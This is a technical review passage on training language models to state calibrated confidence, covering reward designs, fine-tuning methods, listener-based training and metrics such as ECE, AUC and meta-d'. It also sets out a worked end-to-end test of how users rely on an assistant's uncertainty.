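Only the combined reward favours both choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating confidence in it accurately. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the stated confidence equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², so answers more likely to be right receive a higher average reward.

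Some penalties that favour true probabilities lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, the best answer in the example would score 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues show that the method works with penalties that have a suitable upper limit, which the logarithmic penalty lacks.

### The combined reward in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 *HotpotQA* questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence number. The researchers then tested it on *HotpotQA* and six datasets it had not trained on.

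| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Accuracy, new datasets | ECE, new datasets | AUC, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

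The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was right 63% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, the same as if it had always stated 100% confidence. The combined reward corrected this miscalibration with little loss of accuracy. It also did better than a second model trained to judge the answers, which would have doubled the number of models to run.

Asking for an analysis of uncertainty was much less effective than changing the reward. With the same analysis prompt, the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward still had an ECE of 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, and omitting the analysis cut its token use by more than half.

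On *HotpotQA* itself, however, a simpler method might have worked almost as well. In the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUC of 0.72, higher than the 0.69 for stated confidence under the combined reward. Its ECE was 0.36, which a remapping curve could have reduced. The advantage of the combined reward was clearer on the new datasets, where token probability had an AUC of only 0.60.

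An ECE of 0.21 on new datasets is still high. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question, so their confidences added up to more than 100%. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same Brier penalty and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### Numbers the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before this training, three models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their replies. High values were just as common among wrong answers.

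They show mathematically why this slows learning. Let *πᵢ* be the probability that the model states the value *i*, *uᵢ* the average reward for stating it and *J* the average reward over all values. The push towards that value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where *ηᵢ* is the score from which the model computes *πᵢ*. A rare value gets a small push even if it would earn a much better reward.

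Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 replies and 30% in the other. The training push towards 30% is then about 0.004. It would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large, if the model stated the two values equally often. A batch of eight replies also has a 92% chance of including none that state 30%, in which case it provides no evidence that the lower number is better.

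Wang and colleagues therefore add a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and set the target confidence for each reply halfway between the question's success rate and that reply's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right replies get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. Across all 50 replies, the targets still average 0.6.

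In the raw data, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers drew the same number of examples for each target value. They trained the model's confidence number on all replies but its reasoning only on correct ones. The Gemma study filtered its data because a model might learn from wrong answers. Training the reasoning only on correct replies addresses that concern while keeping the low-confidence examples.

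They tested Qwen3-8B on eight sets of maths problems, the subject of its training, and eight sets of general questions.

| Training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUC | General: accuracy | General: ECE | General: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning only | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Combined reward only | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
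| Fine-tuning, then combined reward | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Fine-tuning alone improved ECE but reduced AUC on general questions. Adding it before reinforcement learning improved both measures for all five reward designs Wang and colleagues tried.

They also argue that the combined reward mostly shifts probability among a few high values, without the model learning to tell right replies from wrong ones. During one training run, ECE fell but AUC did not rise. But in the table, AUC on maths rises from 0.72 to 0.82 with the combined reward alone, so bunching limits what the model can learn from the reward but doesn't prevent it from learning.

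Preliminary fine-tuning had a worse side effect in earlier work by Damani and colleagues, who trained a maths model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 before applying the combined reward. Its AUC on maths rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the extra step. Wang and colleagues did not see a similar loss, possibly because they used the model's own replies.

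The form of the rating matters here too. AUC on maths fell from 0.86 to 0.80 when Wang and colleagues had the model choose between "low", "medium" and "high" instead of stating a percentage.

### Rewarding accurate self-judgement

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback* aims to make stated confidence faithful to internal confidence. The model writes a confidence score after each sentence of its reply, and agreement with other sampled replies serves as an estimate of its internal confidence. The reward depends mainly on how closely the scores match this estimate, but also on accuracy, calibration and format.

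The new element is a second judgement. The model predicts what share of its scores are faithful, *F*ₚ, and the software compares this with the measured share, *F*ₘ:

$$Z=1-(F_p-F_m)^2$$

A reply's advantage is how far it beats the average, and it determines how strongly training reinforces that reply. If a reply is more faithful than average for its question, the software multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*.

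For example, a reply might have a faithfulness advantage of 0.20, with 80% of its scores faithful. If the model predicts 80%, *Z* is 1 and the advantage becomes 0.40. If it predicts 30%, *Z* is 0.75 and the advantage becomes 0.35. The poor prediction still gets three-quarters of the increase, so part of the benefit could come from giving faithful replies more weight in general.

The paper reports results up to 63% better than standard reinforcement learning, with no loss of accuracy. The model trained on one dataset, and the gains carried over to ten tasks. In a separate step, another model rewrites the scores as hedges, so a developer can change the style for different users without retraining.

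Human judges preferred the rewritten replies to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. As with *MetaFaith*, this is evidence about how the hedging reads, not whether it helps people spot errors.

### Training against a listener

All the methods so far adjust what a model states. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models according to how a listener would react. One model, the speaker, wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, the listener, estimated whether it would accept each answer. The researchers removed the answer from each reply, so the listener had to rely on the wording rather than its own knowledge of the subject.

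The researchers then ranked the possible outcomes:

| Rank | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best | Listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one |
| Middle | Listener rejects a right answer |
| Worst | Listener accepts a wrong answer |

They built about 14,000 pairs of better and worse replies from this ranking and trained the speaker to prefer the better ones. The speaker can learn any wording that affects the listener, including tone and detail, whereas the matched wording tested in the user experiments requires a developer to choose phrases and thresholds.

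Training with the simulated listener's reactions raised Mistral-7B's AUC from 0.54 to 0.74, while training on correctness alone reached only 0.58.

Five people then judged the answers that the model gave to 100 questions before and after training. The researchers excluded questions whose answers the judges knew.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
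| Accepted wrong answers | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

Before training, people accepted 84% of the model's right answers and 76% of its wrong ones, a difference of 8 points. After training, they accepted 81% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong ones, a difference of 40 points. This is direct evidence that training a model can help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but it comes from only five people and one small model.

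Some of the improvement probably came from the trained model declining to answer. In the larger automated test, the share of replies with no usable answer rose from under 1% to 25%. The trained model tended to decline questions that the untrained model got wrong, and accuracy on the questions it answered stayed about the same. On *TruthfulQA*, truthfulness rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

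The trained model also added more detail to its right answers. Readers already tend to trust detailed replies, which can mislead them, so the training made detail a better guide to whether an answer is right. However, the model's tone could be unpleasant. For example, it wrote "Duh" to support its answer about the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to long texts. A reader uses a text to forecast the answer to a related question, and training rewards texts that lead to well-calibrated forecasts. Simulated readers make the forecasts during training because human readers would be too expensive.

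The trained model also improved the calibration of forecasts by real people. These forecasts were at least about as accurate as those based on texts from models trained for factual accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and, without further training, to biographies, although the test on biographies used only simulated readers.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Transfer | Effect on accuracy |
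|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remapping | Text only | Marked answers | Needs a new curve for each domain | None |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | Text only | Longer prompt and reply | Gains on ten datasets | Disputed |
| Fine-tuning on measured accuracy | Fine-tuning service or model weights | Ten samples per training question and marked answers | Weaker on new subjects, unreliable between confidence tasks | None for GPT-4.1-mini in familiar subjects, a loss of 7.5 points for Gemma |
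| Combined reward | Model weights | Reinforcement learning on thousands of checkable questions | Better than no training, but ECE is still about 0.2 | Small |
| Metacognitive feedback | Model weights | Reinforcement learning, repeated sampling and a rewriting model | Gains on ten tasks | Little or none |
| *LACIE* | Model weights | 100,000 replies judged by a second model | Higher truthfulness on *TruthfulQA* | Little on answered questions, but more refusals |

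Activation steering also needs the weights, and a separate pass for each rating.

Current AUC is a good guide to which method to try. If stated confidence already separates right answers from wrong ones, remapping may be enough. If only sampling consistency separates them, fine-tuning can transfer much of that signal to the stated number. If neither does, methods based on consistency lack a useful target, and the developer needs answers marked right or wrong, or outside evidence.

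Remapping is also useful after training, because trained models are often still miscalibrated on new subjects. The developer must refit the curve whenever the model or the prompt changes. For example, a curve that corrected an overconfident model would make a well-calibrated successor underconfident.

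## Checking the whole chain from model to user

A company that buys or builds an assistant can test whether the assistant communicates its uncertainty well by tracking one set of answers from the model's internal confidence to the user's decision. Separate studies of the model and its users that use different answers can't show where information is lost between the model and the user.

### The steps of the test

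1. Draw at least 200 questions at random from real use, so that users see right and wrong answers in their normal proportions, unlike in the evenly spread sample of Experiment 1. Add a separate set of hard questions to get enough errors to study.
2. Fix the model version, prompt and settings, then collect the answers and mark each one right or wrong.
3. Record internal, stated and user confidence for every answer. The users should belong to the intended audience, see the answers in the real interface and decide whether to act on them.
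4. Compute ECE and AUC for each kind of confidence, separately for the two sets of questions.
5. Find the first link in the chain at which AUC falls.
6. Repeat the test after a change of domain, language or model version.

The tester should write down what counts as a pass before seeing any results.

Errors in marking a model's answers can distort every later measurement. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) first marked trivia answers with software that compared strings of text. The software missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognize a right answer within a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected the marks, a Mistral model fell from first to third of four models ranked by how informative their confidence was. A language model may be a better marker. Steyvers and colleagues cite 97% agreement between GPT-4o and human markers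 on 336 trivia questions. The tester should still mark a sample of long and short answers by hand.

With 200 answers, about a quarter of them wrong, an AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, so small differences may be chance. Scores for individual users are even less certain. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures in people. The average correlation between scores from odd and even trials was only 0.42 with samples of 50 trials, but 0.86 with 100. A tester who collects 40 ratings per person can compare groups of users but shouldn't rank individuals.

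### A worked case of 200 answers

In this invented case, an assistant answers 200 questions about a software product and gets 144 right. It ends each answer with a percentage.

| Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 85% | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 40 | 12 | 28 |

One user reads each answer and estimates the chance that it is right. Users' estimates are 0.9 for 150 answers, of which 109 are right, and 0.7 for the other 50, of which 35 are right.

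| Confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 0 | 0.78 |
| Stated | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| User | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The stated percentages are too high at every level, but AUC is the same for internal and stated confidence. AUC falls almost to chance for users' confidence. ECE does not reflect this drop, because it is 0.13 for both stated and user confidence.

The tester should therefore look at the presentation. Users may miss a percentage that comes after a long explanation, or not know what it measures. To help find the cause, the tester could show the same answers to new users, putting the percentage first for some and adding a sentence that explains it for others. If AUC had already fallen between internal and stated confidence, the developer would need to work on prompting or training instead.

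### Scores that mislead

A system that always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. Cacioli describes an equally accurate system that states 95% on its right answers and 60% on its wrong ones. This second system has an ECE of 0.16, so a test based only on ECE would rank it below the first, even though its stated confidence separates every wrong answer from the right ones.

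ECE also depends on how the tester groups answers into bins. Suppose a system states 62% confidence on 100 answers and gets 50 right, then states 68% on another 100 and gets 80 right. With bins ten points wide, all 200 answers fall between 60% and 70%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so ECE is 0. With bins five points wide, each group is off by 12 points and ECE is 0.12. If the bins are very narrow, each contains few answers, and chance differences count as error. The tester should choose the bins in advance and also report the Brier score, which doesn't use bins.

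AUC depends on how hard the questions are. Rahnev found that people's AUC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions of a task. A new model version could likewise have a higher AUC just because the questions are easier for it. Mixing the two question sets can also inflate AUC, since a system that only distinguished hard questions from easy ones would score above 0.5 on the mixture.

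### Measures that allow for difficulty

Psychologists try to correct for difficulty by comparing the quality of confidence ratings with the quality of the answers. Their usual method comes from signal detection theory, which treats each answer as a decision based on noisy evidence. Suppose a model has to judge whether sentences are positive or negative. Its ability to tell them apart is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

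Here *H* is the share of positive sentences that it calls positive, *F* is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If *H* is 0.84 and *F* is 0.16, *d*′ is about 2.

Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If meta-*d*′ is 1.5 in this example, its ratio to *d*′ is 0.75, so the ratings are less informative than they could be, given how well the model answers. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers.

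*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied these measures to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, came from speech or writing, or was missing a "the", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence ratings were informative but never optimal.

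AUC tended to be higher on easier tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUC and *d*′. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUC differed significantly between tasks but the ratio did not. DeepSeek had a higher AUC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on speech and writing, but a lower ratio. When the models did the same task, AUC and the ratio generally agreed. A tester can therefore use AUC to compare assistants of similar accuracy on the same questions, but should be much more careful when using it to compare results across subject areas.

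Most questions people ask an assistant have more than two possible answers, and Cacioli argues that meta-*d*′ is not well defined for them. An analyst can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options, but *d*′ and meta-*d*′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, which forces their ratio close to 1. Cacioli has replaced earlier ratios that had this flaw. The survey by Liu and colleagues still cites the old results, including a claim that AUC and the ratio ranked models in opposite orders.

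Servajean and Servajean accept that the assumptions may fail outside two-choice tasks, but recommend meta-*d*′ wherever it applies. Even there, the ratio can be unstable. Rahnev compared people's ratios on different days, using 200 trials each time, and found a reliability of only 0.29. The rating scale also affects the ratio. Liu and colleagues cite work by Dai in which models got better ratios on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100.

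Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed a measure based on how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues use a version that also works for open questions:

$$I=\frac{H(Z)-H(Z\mid B)}{H(Z)}$$

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and *H*(*Z* | *B*) is the uncertainty that remains when the analyst knows the answer's confidence bin. For a group of answers with accuracy *p*, the uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. In the invented case, 72% of the answers are right, which gives 0.86 bits. Knowing the stated confidence leaves an average of 0.68 bits, so it removes 21% of the uncertainty, while knowing the user's confidence removes less than 0.1%.

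This measure doesn't reflect calibration, because it uses the confidence figures only to sort answers into bins. It also doesn't fully correct for accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a choice between two equally likely options. Someone who is right 70% of the time conveys 0.12 bits if they are equally sure of every answer, and 0.40 bits if they are certain of some and guess the rest. Meyen and colleagues therefore score each judge by where the information they convey falls between the lowest and highest amounts possible at their accuracy. But when a question has many possible answers, calculating this score takes more information than a single answer and confidence figure provide.

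The choice of measure may matter little in practice. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, Fitousi (2025) found that information measures correlated strongly with the meta-*d*′ ratio when people matched faces. In Cacioli's tests, the information measure ranked the four models in the same order as AUC. For most acceptance tests, AUC on a fixed set of questions should be enough if the tester also reports accuracy.

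### What users believe and what they do

People sometimes act on answers they doubt, so the tester should record decisions as well as confidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and argues that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. It defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice.

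Measuring only overall accuracy can hide both errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects could cancel out in an average.

Suppose users in the invented case act on 130 of the 144 right answers and 50 of the 56 wrong ones. That means they act on 89% of the wrong answers and reject 10% of the right ones. They act on 180 answers in total but rated only 150 at 0.9, so they act on at least 30 that they rated at 0.7.

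The tester can learn more by asking users for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two useful rates: how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one, and how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. Without the initial answer, the tester can't tell whether someone who accepted a right answer already knew it.

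A question about confidence should also specify whether it refers to the model's response or the user's own final answer. Villavicencio and colleagues asked people about both. Confidence in the final answer was 4.25 out of 5 in the baseline condition and 3.96 with one type of uncertainty display, but the researchers report no such effect on confidence in the model's response.

### Letting costs set the threshold

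The right level of caution depends on what each error costs. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs *L* and losing a right one costs *M*. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pM*. Accepting is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{L}{L+M}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, 0.8 if a wrong answer is four times as bad as losing a right one, and about 0.95 if it is 20 times as bad. The table applies these thresholds to the 200 invented answers. Losing a right answer counts as 1 unit of harm, and users accept every answer the assistant gives.

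| Answers that the assistant withholds | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 4 | Wrong answer costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 224 | 1,120 |
| The 40 with internal confidence of 0.30 | **40** | 124 | 572 |
| The 100 with 0.70 or less | 64 | **94** | 254 |
| All 200 | 144 | 144 | **144** |

When the penalty for a wrong answer is 20, withholding every answer gives the lowest total penalty, so nobody should act on this assistant's answers without checking them. When the penalty is lower, withholding only the doubtful answers can help a lot. When Cacioli kept the more confident half of each model's answers, accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for the base version of Llama 3 and from 63% to 80% for Gemma 2.

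The threshold works only if the confidence figures are calibrated. When a wrong answer carries a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.8. The middle group has a stated confidence of 85%, so software that relied on that figure would release the group, even though only 70% of its answers are right. The total penalty would be 124 instead of 94, and the problem would not show up in the AUC.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources of loss: relying on an AI too much or too little, and relying on it in the wrong cases. We can apply a simplified version of this method to the invented users. If accepting a wrong answer loses 4 units and rejecting a right one loses 1, their decisions lose 50 × 4 + 14 = 214 units, which is 120 more than the best policy in the table. If the 20 answers they rejected had all come from the group with the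 lowest internal confidence, about 14 would have been wrong, and the loss would have been about 42 × 4 + 6 = 174. So about 40 of the 120 units come from rejecting answers other than the most doubtful ones, and about 80 come from rejecting too few.

Hedging can lead to a smaller loss than withholding if users respond by checking the answer. Suppose each check adds a loss of *k* and always reveals an error. The assistant should then answer plainly when *p* is above 1 − *k*/*L*, withhold the answer when *p* is below *k*/*M*, and hedge in between. With *L* = 4, *M* = 1 and *k* = 0.6, the limits are 0.85 and 0.60. The assistant would state 100 answers plainly, hedge 60 and withhold 40, for a total loss of 88. But the users in this case ignore stated confidence, so hedges may do little until the developer fixes the presentation, while withholding would still work.

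A developer can also describe the consequences of a wrong answer in the prompt. When Servajean and Servajean told models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk, the models usually became less likely to give it. GPT-5 did so in all three tasks. The models still had to choose one of the two answers, so this doesn't show that they would hedge or decline at the right threshold.

### Repeating the test after a change

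A model that passes in one subject may not pass in another. In Cacioli's tests, Gemma 2's token probabilities removed 28% of the uncertainty about correctness on pop culture questions, but only 8% on science and technology questions. Testing in another language requires users who speak it as well as new questions, because people respond differently to hedges in different languages.

Testers should give the old and new versions of a model the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues compare models before and after training by resampling the test questions at random many times, keeping both results for each question together. If the middle 95% of the differences in AUC (new minus old) lies below zero, the new version's confidence is probably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even if the version is more accurate. New users should then rate both versions' answers, since a change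 in length or tone can affect users' confidence even when the model's own confidence scores stay the same.
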